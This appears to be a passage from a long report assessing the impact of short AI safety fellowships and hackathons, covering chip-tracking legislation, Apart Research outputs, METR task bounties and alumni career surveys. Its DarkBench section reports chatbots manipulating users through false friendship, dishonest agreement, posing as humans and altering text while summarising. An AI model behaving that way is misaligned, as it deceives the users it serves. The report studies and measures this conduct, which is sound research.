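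However, this research did not come from the IAPS fellowship, so it does not count as evidence for short programmes. IAPS had published it by May 2024, before the fellowship's first cohort began, and lists its authors as a researcher and a consultant. One fellow in the 2024 cohort, Tao Burga, co-wrote a related paper with another think tank on the potential value of on-chip mechanisms to US chip firms, but IAPS does not connect that paper to the bill.

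### Who persuaded Congress?

Even for the staff paper, it is hard to say how much of the bill to credit to IAPS. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, its sponsors credited other sources. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Huizenga mentions the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry. IAPS says the Action Plan also reflects its recommendations, so IAPS may have influenced the bill indirectly, but the sponsors' statement doesn't confirm that.

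Other people were making the same argument. Reuters' article on the bill's origins, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, quotes Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, on why officials need location data. When a report recommended location verification in June 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) noted that other researchers and lawmakers had already suggested it. Collaboration between think tanks makes credit even harder to assign. Grunewald and Fist (2025) wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* for the Center for a New American Security while Grunewald worked at IAPS and Fist at the Institute for Progress. If Congress acts on such a paper, all three organisations can truthfully claim to have contributed.

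An indictment the week before the committee vote may have mattered more than any of them. Prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro, a server company, of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment added urgency to the effort.

Some of the most useful evidence was private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A remark like this from the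 company that makes the chips could easily outweigh a think tank's paper, but nobody outside those meetings would have known about it if Foster hadn't disclosed it.

IAPS fellows may draft briefings or review draft legislation, and this work can also have effects that the public doesn't see. A lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt its influence than it would be for a technical method, which usually leaves traces in code or safety documents. But it doesn't justify assuming that the private influence was large. Fellowship organisers could ask officials, some months after they receive a memo, what they did with it and what they would have done without it.

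As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The requirement has become looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including timed messages and periodic inspections. Congress may therefore pass the law without deciding whether IAPS's preferred method works.

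### Questions that a few months can answer

Whether a regulator can verify a chip's location is largely a question of fact, so a small team can make real progress on it in a few months by reviewing known methods, working through an example and estimating the cost. The answer may still need refining. For example, Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it. They propose identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, which worked in up to 100% of cases in small tests. Feasibility therefore depends on how capable a smuggler the system has to stop, which researchers can also test.

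Questions about what a law covers are also manageable, as are some economic questions. GovAI researchers analysed how Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may require companies to label the activity of AI agents. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates with one in the US, and found that the totals were similar. The estimate is provisional because nobody had yet built one that large in the Emirates, but it gives officials reason to doubt that lower costs explain American companies' interest in building there. Michael held a one-year post at GovAI, so although the question was manageable, this is not an example of a three-month result.

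Whether the US should stop China from buying advanced chips depends on how fast AI will advance, how China would respond and how much commercial loss is acceptable for a security gain. The narrower argument over tracking chips also involves a trade-off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could make American chips less secure. Engineers can look for the vulnerabilities, but they can't decide how much added risk is worth accepting to catch more smugglers.

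Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. Righetti considered a scenario in which AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The estimated yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Eleven expert reviewers and forecasters gave similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty. The result is valuable to a government deciding how strictly to regulate, but it depends on an assumption about what AI will do, and such assumptions can be badly wrong. In another GovAI project, researchers found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

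No short policy fellowship is documented as having settled a strategic question for a government. The evidence on factual questions is only slightly better. Fellows have contributed to ongoing official processes, but the public record doesn't show that a fellow's finding decided any of them.

A fellow can work on a factual part of a strategic question. In the 2024 IAPS cohort, Romeo Dean studied how well major powers can monitor each other's progress in AI. A government has much less reason to sign a treaty if it can't detect cheating, although monitoring is only one factor in that decision.

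The Commerce Department may soon need to know how well different methods detect diverted chips. The March text of the Chip Security Act would give it a year from enactment to require some detection mechanism. IAPS's next fellowship runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with that deadline intact, a fellow could compare how many diverted chips would be caught by inspections and by timed messages, and give the department the results about seven months before it has to act.

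## What weekend hackathons have produced and who used it

A hackathon team has a weekend to find out who might use its work, compared with about three months for a policy fellow, and often has no experience in the field. Apart Research has run AI safety hackathons since November 2022, so some of the results have had time to reach users.

### From a weekend report to a paper

After a hackathon, promising teams can spend a few weeks in the Studio, which Apart Research added in late 2024. Teams with the best proposals can then spend some months in the Fellowship. Studio teams can book feedback sessions and fill in a short progress form each week, according to Apart's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*.

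Apart Research expects most people to leave early because the later stages of its program cost much more per person. In its November 2025 appeal to donors, it described "a wide entry and a narrow exit". A hackathon for 300 or more people costs about $12,500, or roughly $42 each. A place in the Studio costs about $1,000, and a place in the Fellowship costs about $5,000, as much as 120 hackathon places.

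| | By November 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 45 | 55 "events" (about January 2026) |
| Participants | over 5,000 | over 6,000 (about January 2026) |
| Reports | 485 | at least 771 (June 2026) |
| Fellows | 105 | – |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 (about January 2026) |
| Job placements | 30 | – |

The January figures come from Apart Research's Meetup page. The "events" may include gatherings other than hackathons, since ten more hackathons in about two months would be a lot for an organisation that ran five between June and November 2025. The later number of reports is a minimum, which adds 70 reports from a January hackathon on AI manipulation, described by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, and 216 from June 2026 to the 485 from November.

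Apart's fellows wrote 22 papers, and its hackathons produced 485 reports, a ratio of 4.5%. This ratio does not measure how often hackathon reports succeed, because the number of papers depends on months of further work and on how many fellows Apart could afford. In November 2025 Apart said it could not support all its qualified applicants, so some good reports probably went no further for lack of money. One paper can also grow out of several hackathons, and people can become fellows without attending any. In May 2026, for example, Apart took direct applications for a part-time fellowship on writing secure programs. Timing also distorts the ratio, since adding the 70 reports from January lowers it to 4.0% even though those teams had had no time to get a paper through peer review.

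Measuring a true success rate would require following every report from one event. The closest available figure comes from a 2023 hackathon on the risks of interacting AI agents. According to Apart Research, two of its 21 projects (about 10%) became workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Apart chose this event as an example for a funding application, so it was probably one of the better ones.

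### Bogotá and Mexico in June 2026

Two local teams published their attendance and costs for the Global South hackathon of June 2026. In Bogotá, 33 people came to a rented house on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted 11 reports (Gelves, 2026, *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*). The Mexican hubs had 65 participants in Mérida, Guadalajara and online, who submitted 19 projects (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026, *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*).

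| | Bogotá | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| People attending | 33 | 65 |
| Reports | 11 | 19 |
| Local spending | about $3,430 | about $2,300 |
| Spending per person | $104 | $35 |
| Spending per report | about $310 | about $120 |
| Reports in the top fifth of all 216 | 6 | 1 |

Free venues explain much of the difference in cost. Universities and government partners lent the Mexican team space, while the Bogotá budget covered a house with beds, seven catered meals and travel for people from other cities.

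Both totals leave out much of the reports' cost. Apart paid centrally for prizes, judging and the online platform. Gelves worked unpaid for six weeks, on nights and weekends around a full-time job. If that came to 15 hours a week at $30 an hour, it would add $2,700 and raise the cost of a Bogotá report from about $310 to about $560. The Mexican team prepared for three months, and its weekend for 65 participants relied on people in 42 roles (6 organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers).

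Participants in Bogotá also paid for their own computing, although Apart had told donors that each hackathon team receives $400 of free computing. The largest omission is probably the participants' time, an average of about 57 hours per report if the 25 authors worked 25 hours each.

At four to eight pages each, 216 reports come to about 860 to 1,730 pages. No official will read that much to find one useful result, so most readers will depend on the judges.

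### What the judges' rankings measure

Judges placed six of Bogotá's 11 reports in the top fifth, where an average group of that size would have about two, and Bogotá won 4 of the event's 13 awards. Of the 19 Mexican projects, one placed in the top fifth and four in the top half, where an average group of that size would have about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. Montalvo and colleagues reasonably call the Mexican result notable for people with almost no research experience in the field, though it was below average for the event.

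Selection may explain much of the gap. The Bogotá organizers had 179 applicants for about 40 places, asked each applicant what problem they would work on, and gave priority to those who already knew something about AI safety. The Mexican participants were mostly students and people early in their careers, largely from two partner universities.

Because reports are ranked against one another, a fifth of them will be in the top fifth whether the event went well or badly. Apart also fixed the number of winners by region, with three places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. According to the Bengaluru invitation to the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, judges would come from each team's own region. If the other hubs also used regional judges, some of the difference between regions may come from how strict the judges were.

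A high rank also doesn't show that a finding is correct or that anyone needed it. Even a judge who can spot a weak method in a short report can't easily tell whether the experiment would give the same result if repeated.

Coldron, one of the Bogotá winners, is an open dataset and analysis of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. The organisers had announced that a congressman who co-wrote Colombia's bill on autonomous weapons would take part, but he cancelled. A dataset like this could plausibly matter to someone drafting such a bill if it gave them reason to change the text and arrived before a vote. Coldron won $1,000, but the prize isn't evidence that it met either condition.

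Apart accepted one of the 19 Mexican projects into its Fellowship. The project proposes a way to measure how vulnerable a middle power is in AI, along with regulations to protect its sovereignty. The team now has months to find out whether a government wants to use the measure or adopt the regulations.

### DarkBench and the EU AI Office

One of Apart's most prominent results is a test of whether chatbots manipulate their users. A dark pattern is a design that steers people against their own intentions, often for profit. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for six kinds in chatbots:

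- favouring the developer's own products
- cultivating a false friendship to keep the user
- reinforcing the user's opinions dishonestly
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

For each kind, the team wrote some prompts by hand, had language models write more in the same style, and reviewed the results. The team gave each of the resulting 660 prompts once to each of 14 models, and three AI judges checked each of the 9,240 conversations for the pattern in question. Human experts reviewed samples of the judges' work.

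The judges found the dark pattern in 48% of conversations on average. Rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern (79%) and dishonest agreement the least common (13%).

The 48% comes from prompts the team wrote to provoke manipulation, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in daily use. The team also couldn't test the models with the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. The test is better suited to comparing models, although the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two judges about Gemini models' brand bias. GPT-4o favoured its developer's products in 63% of the relevant conversations and Mistral 7B in 1%. Kran and colleagues go too far when they say that some models are "explicitly designed" to do this, because a test of behaviour can't show what a developer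 intended.

Apart Research says the work led to an invitation for Esben Kran, then its chief executive, to give the EU AI Office technical assistance on tests for manipulation. The office helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some manipulative techniques, so it has an obvious use for such tests. The result would reach the third level of evidence if the office had run DarkBench or borrowed its categories. The invitation alone falls slightly short, because a government can want an expert's advice without adopting the expert's benchmark.

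The weekend also deserves only modest credit for the paper that attracted attention. Kran and colleagues say the work originated in Apart's research sprints, but they later tested nine dark patterns before settling on six, and they had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The lead author ran the organisation that hosted the hackathons and another author worked at METR, an AI evaluator, so the paper was not the work of newcomers.

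### A critique for Meta

*Rethinking CyberSecEval*, another project on Apart's list of highlights, criticises the cybersecurity tests that Meta used for its Llama models. Apart says the critique went directly to Meta's internal team at a conference. That put it in front of people well placed to change the tests, which is more than most short projects achieve. Apart doesn't report what the team did with it. One way to look for an effect is to check whether later versions of the tests fixed the problems it raised.

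Apart does not say that this project began at a hackathon, so the project is better evidence for the whole sequence than for the weekend hackathon alone. Apart also credits the critique with helping its staff get a place on a panel at the EU AI Office's first workshop on evaluations. As with DarkBench, the best-documented benefit was to the researchers' reputation.

*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the team that wrote the critique, proposes a way to score the quality of question-and-answer benchmarks using both human and AI evaluators, and tries it on cybersecurity benchmarks. The method could help anyone who has to choose between benchmarks, whereas a critique of one benchmark mainly helps the people who maintain it.

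### Case studies for a report on multi-agent risks

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, was a partner in the 2023 hackathon on interacting AI agents. It wanted material for a report and had a deadline. More than 150 people signed up, and according to Apart Research, two contributions from the event went into the report.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and illustrate them with 13 case studies. They write that the case studies were "partially generated" by the hackathon, but don't identify which ones came from it.

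Three of the case studies are new experiments. In one, researchers trained a GPT-3.5 model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. An experiment of this size could fit into a weekend, although Hammond and colleagues don't say that this one did.

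The foundation asked for material and used it, and most hackathons have no documented outcome as good as this. It still doesn't count as uptake, because the foundation is not a developer, an evaluator, a government or a standards body. The material may have reached more readers through the report, since the organisers had discussed it beforehand with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. But the report came out in February 2025, more than a year after the hackathon, so doing the work in a weekend did little to get the findings to readers sooner.

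### Evaluation tasks for METR

In March 2024, METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, joined Apart Research for the Code Red hackathon, where participants could build tasks METR needed. Each task needed instructions, files, tools and a way to check the agent's work. One suggested task was to set up a new server so that nobody could track its network traffic.

Participants could earn $20 for a good idea, $200 for a detailed specification, and up to $4,500 for a working version of a task that would take a professional ten hours. Apart estimated that a specification would take 2 to 6 hours and a working version another 6 to 12, plus testing. A well-prepared team could therefore finish a working version in a weekend. METR provided a standard format, a database of ideas and office hours with its staff.

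METR is an evaluator, so every task it used counts as uptake, but the number is uncertain. Apart Research describes "the creation of hundreds of Tasks for METR", while METR doesn't say on its own task bounty pages how many came from the hackathon.

METR reported paying out over $100,000 for tasks through its bounty, but this total doesn't show how much went to hackathon participants. The bounty was open to everyone and started before the hackathon, and METR accepted submissions until November 2024.

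At METR's basic rate of $300 for each hour a professional would need, the $100,000 total would pay for about 330 hours of tasks. METR asked for tasks longer than two hours, so that is fewer than 170 tasks from all contributors together. Unless METR ended up spending much more, Apart's "hundreds" probably includes ideas, specifications or several variants of the same task. METR may be able to check this in its records, because a local host, Safe AI Lausanne, told participants to submit ideas with the referral code "Code Red".

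### When the pay depends on the measurement

METR paid contributors more for longer tasks, which created a problem for the measurements it wanted to make. It uses the tasks to estimate how long a job an AI system can complete, where a job's length is the time a skilled person needs for it.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* was written by someone who built one task for HCAST, a METR task collection. The contributor had to recruit a tester to work through the task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. None of the people METR paid to attempt the task under observation succeeded, so METR relied mainly on the tester's reported time. The contributor trusts that the tester reported it honestly, but at $300 an hour, reporting 15 hours instead of 10 would have raised the bounty from $3,000 to $4,500. Overreporting would also have made any AI system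 that later completed the task look more capable than it was.

The contributor built this task in April 2024, the month after the Code Red hackathon, and does not connect the two. The incentives were much the same, since the hackathon also tied its largest prizes to task length.

METR had some protection because it made the final estimate and could run its own test. Even so, its data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the overall trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected the estimates well, or most of these tasks may have been so hard that the AI models of the time failed them anyway, so the listed times had little effect on the trend. In the second case, the errors will begin to matter once models can complete such tasks.

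METR's observed attempts probably had the opposite bias. Testers could drop a task when they got stuck, and METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. It then averaged only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

An organiser can avoid the payment problem by offering a flat fee, or by asking someone with nothing to gain to time the task. The second option is expensive. A METR researcher told the contributor in a reply that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people.

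Secrecy is also hard to guarantee with outside contributors. METR asked them to keep their tasks off the public web so that AI models would not learn the answers in training. One contributor points out that METR could hardly have known if someone had reused a task elsewhere. Such leaks are more likely at an open hackathon, where people share ideas and look for teammates.

### What fits into two days

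Participants can build a test item in a weekend, especially when the organisation that wants it has already specified the format. The item is useful on its own, provided someone else checks it before adding it to a larger set.

Teams can also produce a demonstration in two days. One clear failure, such as two driving models blocking an ambulance, is enough to show that a problem can happen. Estimating how often it would happen on real roads takes far more work.

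Critiquing a published test also suits a hackathon, because the team has nothing to build first and finding one serious flaw can change how people use the test. The critique's value still depends on whether it reaches the people who run the test, as the CyberSecEval critique did.

Even a failed first attempt can be informative. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues argue that many independent attempts can show which problems are tractable and what a field has overlooked. If twenty teams try an obvious way to screen DNA orders and all get stuck at the same point, a funder has a reason to pay for a different approach. But the teams have to report their failures, and someone has to compare them. Prizes for the most impressive projects give teams little reason to report failures. Participants may also arrive with the wrong aim. In Mexico, a three-hour rehearsal on the first day showed that many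 expected to build a product, and mentors had to redirect them towards research.

Reliable comparisons between models require follow-up work. DarkBench compared 14 models using 660 reviewed prompts and 27,720 separate judgements by AI models. Showing that a safeguard holds is harder still, because a team that fails to break it in two days may have run out of time. Some attacks are also unsuitable for an open event. The organisers of the April 2026 biosecurity hackathon ruled out tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, and planned to check reports for dangerous information before releasing them.

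Follow-up can start quickly if someone has arranged it in advance. The organisers of the January 2026 manipulation hackathon had coordinated with a Paris workshop so that the top teams could present posters there less than seven weeks later. Funding can also come from a potential user of the results, such as the UK AI Security Institute. According to Apart Research, the institute awarded £60,000 in research grants to one team that Apart supported.

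## Surveys and career tracking of participants

Few hackathon reports have a documented user, and Apart Research counts job placements alongside papers when it appeals to donors. Other short programmes similarly argue that many participants go on to work in AI safety, even if hardly anyone uses the research they produce. Participants' careers are easier to trace than the use of their research, but harder to credit to a programme, because none of the figures below compares participants with similar applicants who didn't get in.

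### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of those surveyed, 72 (46%) replied. Among them, 78% were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, with 49% doing so in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

The response rate implies about 157 alumni, so roughly 85 did not reply. The true share of alumni working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. The survey's estimate was probably close, since MATS now reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

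During or since the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong (45%). MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Since only 68% had published, this is presumably 78% of those with a publication, or about 38 respondents.

MATS pooled the "possibly" and "probably" answers, so the effect could be modest or large. About ten of the 38 respondents would owe their publication to MATS if they all chose "possibly" and meant a one-in-four chance, but about 28 would if they all chose "probably" and meant three in four.

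The summer 2023 MATS stipend was $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without pay. These people might well have found another way into the field, although their answer also shows how much they valued the programme. A few alumni reported harm. One left feeling out of place in the AI safety community, and another had moved into technical research because of MATS but wasn't sure this was a good thing.

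In 2026 MATS was still preparing an updated analysis. Its September job advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes the organisation's understanding of its impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst was due to start by 1 December and would first have to build a reliable system for collecting data on fellows' careers and research. It will therefore probably be some time before MATS has better estimates of the value of an additional fellow or mentor.

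MATS has a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. When alumni explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three, with 75 mentions between them, all help a person get noticed by employers. For many alumni, this kind of help seems to have mattered at least as much as improving their skills. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply, and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

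### What counts as working in AI safety

A high share of alumni can be "working in AI safety" even when AI safety organisations hired only a minority of them. MATS followed up the 36 fellows in one extension phase in 2024 and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third of the 36 were doing independent research, 22% were doing PhDs, and only 6%, or about two people, worked at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found a job.

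*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay's study of LinkedIn profiles, also estimates that about 80% of fellows still work in AI safety. Clay produced this number quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without a formal definition, and calls it directional. The study includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, so it misses anyone who left the field and dropped the fellowship from their profile. Clay also estimates that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where some may be making AI more capable without making it safer.

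Among the seven fellowships with more than 30 alumni in Clay's data, the share who went on to another fellowship ranged from 7% at MATS to 20% at ERA. A second fellowship can make sense for someone who needs six months to change careers instead of three, but it counts as staying in the field even if the person took it because nobody had offered them a job.

### AI Safety Camp and the cost of a new researcher

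Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tries to determine how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp, using a survey and a search of participants' publication records.

Of 249 participants across all the camps, 24 answered the survey. Four of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. But people with strong feelings about a programme are the most likely to reply. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

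To reduce this bias, Arb Research looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online. It found 21 who had no relevant publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project and any follow-up to it. The later publications could be about AI in general, so some of the 21 may never have worked on safety. Arb then removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101. From this, Arb assumed with 70% confidence that a similar camp would turn 5 to 10% of its participants into new researchers.

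The range is too narrow because, with eight cases out of 101, chance alone gives a 70% range of about 5 to 11%, before accounting for doubt about whether the camp caused the change. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may have entered the field anyway. The method can also undercount, because it excludes experienced researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch fields, as well as people who went into policy work or started an organisation without publishing anything.

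Arb then estimated what each new researcher costs:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (participants × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. The last two columns of the table below give Arb's four cost estimates. The 1.6% column applies the same formula to the survey's lowest rate, for which Arb did not estimate costs.

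| Yearly budget | 1.6% converted | 5% converted | 10% converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | about $37,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | about $187,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's summary gives only the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000. All four estimates span a factor of ten, mostly because the budget varies by a factor of five, while the conversion rate varies by a factor of two. For comparison, Arb found that Long-Term Future Fund grants for building skills averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every such grant created a new researcher, the camp would be cheaper per researcher on three of the four estimates.

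These costs leave out the participants' time. If each of 100 people put in 130 hours, as the 2026 camp expected of its collaborators, the total would be 13,000 hours. That is 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each new researcher, worth $39,000 to $78,000 at $30 an hour. At either conversion rate, the time is worth more than the cash spent, even with the larger budget. Participants who didn't become researchers may still have learned something useful.

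The camp also grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, not counting research leads, so a rate measured in small camps may not hold in larger ones. Arb also counted every new researcher equally because it declined to judge the quality of their work. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a few people like him could contribute more to the field than all the others combined.

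Arb had a conflict of interest in assessing the camp. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and both of Arb's directors are camp alumni with friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. One of the respondents who called the camp pivotal was Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, whom the assessment presents as typical of the researchers the camp produces. The survey had so few replies that one such respondent noticeably affects the result. The count of eight is less affected, because it relies largely on publication records.

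### Anthropic's fellows as the programme grew

Anthropic hires many of its own fellows, so it can observe that outcome directly. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the original programme as six months long, with 10 to 15 places. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) gives the hiring figure for that first cohort, which dates from December 2025. Anthropic gave the overall figures in autumn 2026.

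| | First cohort | All cohorts since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10 to 15 planned | over 200 |
| Length | 6 months | now 4 months |
| Published | over 80% | over 65% |
| Joined Anthropic full-time | about 40% | over 35% of past cohorts |

Both percentages are lower for the larger group, but recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the difference doesn't show that the programme has got worse. If 80% of fellows eventually publish and about 38 of the 200 have not yet had time, the overall figure would be 65% even with no change in quality.

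Records from MATS suggest that such delays are common. In its *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the share of extension fellows with a publication is lower in each more recent cohort, going from 31 of 33 to 37 of 46 and then 47 of 75. MATS warns that comparing these rates confuses the programme's effect with the time fellows have had to publish.

The decline at Anthropic could also be real. The fellowship is now two months shorter, and with hundreds of fellows, the company may not be able to give each one as much time with a senior researcher. The two publication figures may also measure different things, since the first refers to research papers and the second to published work, which could include software or blog posts. If it does, the rate of publishing papers fell by more than the figures suggest. Publication rates for each cohort, all measured a year after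 the fellowship ended, would help separate these explanations.

The small fall in the hiring rate is even weaker evidence, because in a cohort of 15 the difference between 40% and 35% is less than one person. The number of people hired has clearly risen. If 150 fellows had finished by autumn 2026, more than 50 would have joined the company, compared with about six from the first cohort.

A hiring rate also depends on how many people the company wants to hire. If Anthropic stopped hiring, the rate would fall sharply even if the fellows had improved. Still, a job offer is stronger evidence of a fellow's ability than a survey answer, because the company has watched the person work for months and has to pay their salary.

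### Does the field need more junior researchers?

A participant who would not have entered the field without the program may still add little to it if someone equally good would otherwise have taken the same job. The value of a new junior researcher therefore depends on how scarce such researchers are.

Young AI safety researchers are probably not very scarce. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek finds that existing programmes bring in many of them, while organisations struggle to find senior researchers who could supervise them. Experienced operations staff are also hard to find, as are fieldbuilders, who run training programmes and help newcomers find work. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, though together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

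MATS heard much the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so organisations turn away promising people even when they have the money to hire them. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it, and judgement about which questions to pursue to become more important. Fellows who carry out a mentor's idea may therefore mostly practise the work that AI is taking over first.

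Arb raised a similar doubt about funding. If a company or government pays a new researcher's salary, the charity that paid for the training gets the later work for free. If the charity has to pay the salary too, each new researcher competes with existing ones for its money, and training more people won't advance the field if money is the limit.

Such doubts have led some organisers to argue for training generalists instead, who can manage projects, run organisations and hire others. Zurek notes at least three forum posts in mid-April 2026 alone on how hard it is to fill these roles. One good head of operations could let an organisation take on several more researchers. Vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but by Zurek's anecdotal account almost none meet the organisation's expectations, often because they don't know the field well enough. People usually gain that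 knowledge through research fellowships, which select for research skill, so a gifted organiser without a research record has trouble getting in.

Critics of research-heavy training think it also steers people into the wrong careers. Newcomers see mostly research fellowships and conclude that research is the only way to contribute. Some of them later become managers or policy advocates, though the field selected them for research talent. But a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, while an experienced manager can't easily learn enough technical material to decide which experiments to fund. This is a good reason to have researchers lead research teams, but a much weaker reason to have them run finances or events.

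The evidence for these shortages is thin. Zurek had been in the field for only four months, relied partly on unpublished data, and warns that much of the public information comes from a few sources, including MATS. Some shortages may have little to do with training. Zurek observes that founding or leading an AI safety organisation involves more risk and responsibility than technical research but often brings no more reward. If that is why so few people want to lead, better pay might help more than another fellowship.

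### Speed, screening and new organisations

A programme can be worthwhile even if all its participants would have entered the field eventually. If 100 fellows each start useful work six months earlier, the field gains 50 person-years of work. The 2024 MATS survey suggests a smaller gain, at least for publications. Of the alumni surveyed, 10% said the programme had brought their publications forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Fellows who qualify sooner also gain very little time if they then wait six months for a vacancy.

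Programmes also help employers decide whom to hire. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications, and valued fellowships because they allow months of observation.

A programme designed for screening would differ from one designed for research. Some employers told MATS they would prefer four-week trials, which could assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others thought three months was too short to tell whether someone could work without close supervision.

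Founders are the best answer to the complaint that the field has too many juniors, because a new organisation can create jobs and eventually develop senior staff. According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". In autumn 2026, MATS opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders.

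However, more than one programme can claim the same success. AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two founders of Apollo Research among their alumni, along with four people who took jobs there. Both programmes may have been necessary for these outcomes. But 21.5% of fellows in Clay's data had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the careers and organisations that each programme reports would count many of them twice.

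## Application scores, mentor ratings and the missing comparison group

Career outcomes take years to appear, so organisers would benefit from an earlier sign that a fellow is doing good work. MATS has collected several possible signs. A 10 May 2026 analysis of MATS selection data compares application scores from several cohorts with mentors' ratings, grades for research plans and later publications.

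The website with the analysis lists no author. The analysis draws on internal records, refers to "our composite" score and recommends changes to autumn 2026 admissions, so it almost certainly comes from someone working at or for MATS. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent ran at least part of it. The summaries don't always match the detailed results. For example, MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives a sample of 37 fellows for one result in cohort 7, while the detailed report on that result uses 57. The figures below come from the detailed reports.

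### What application scores predict

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis averages the four marks into one rating, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
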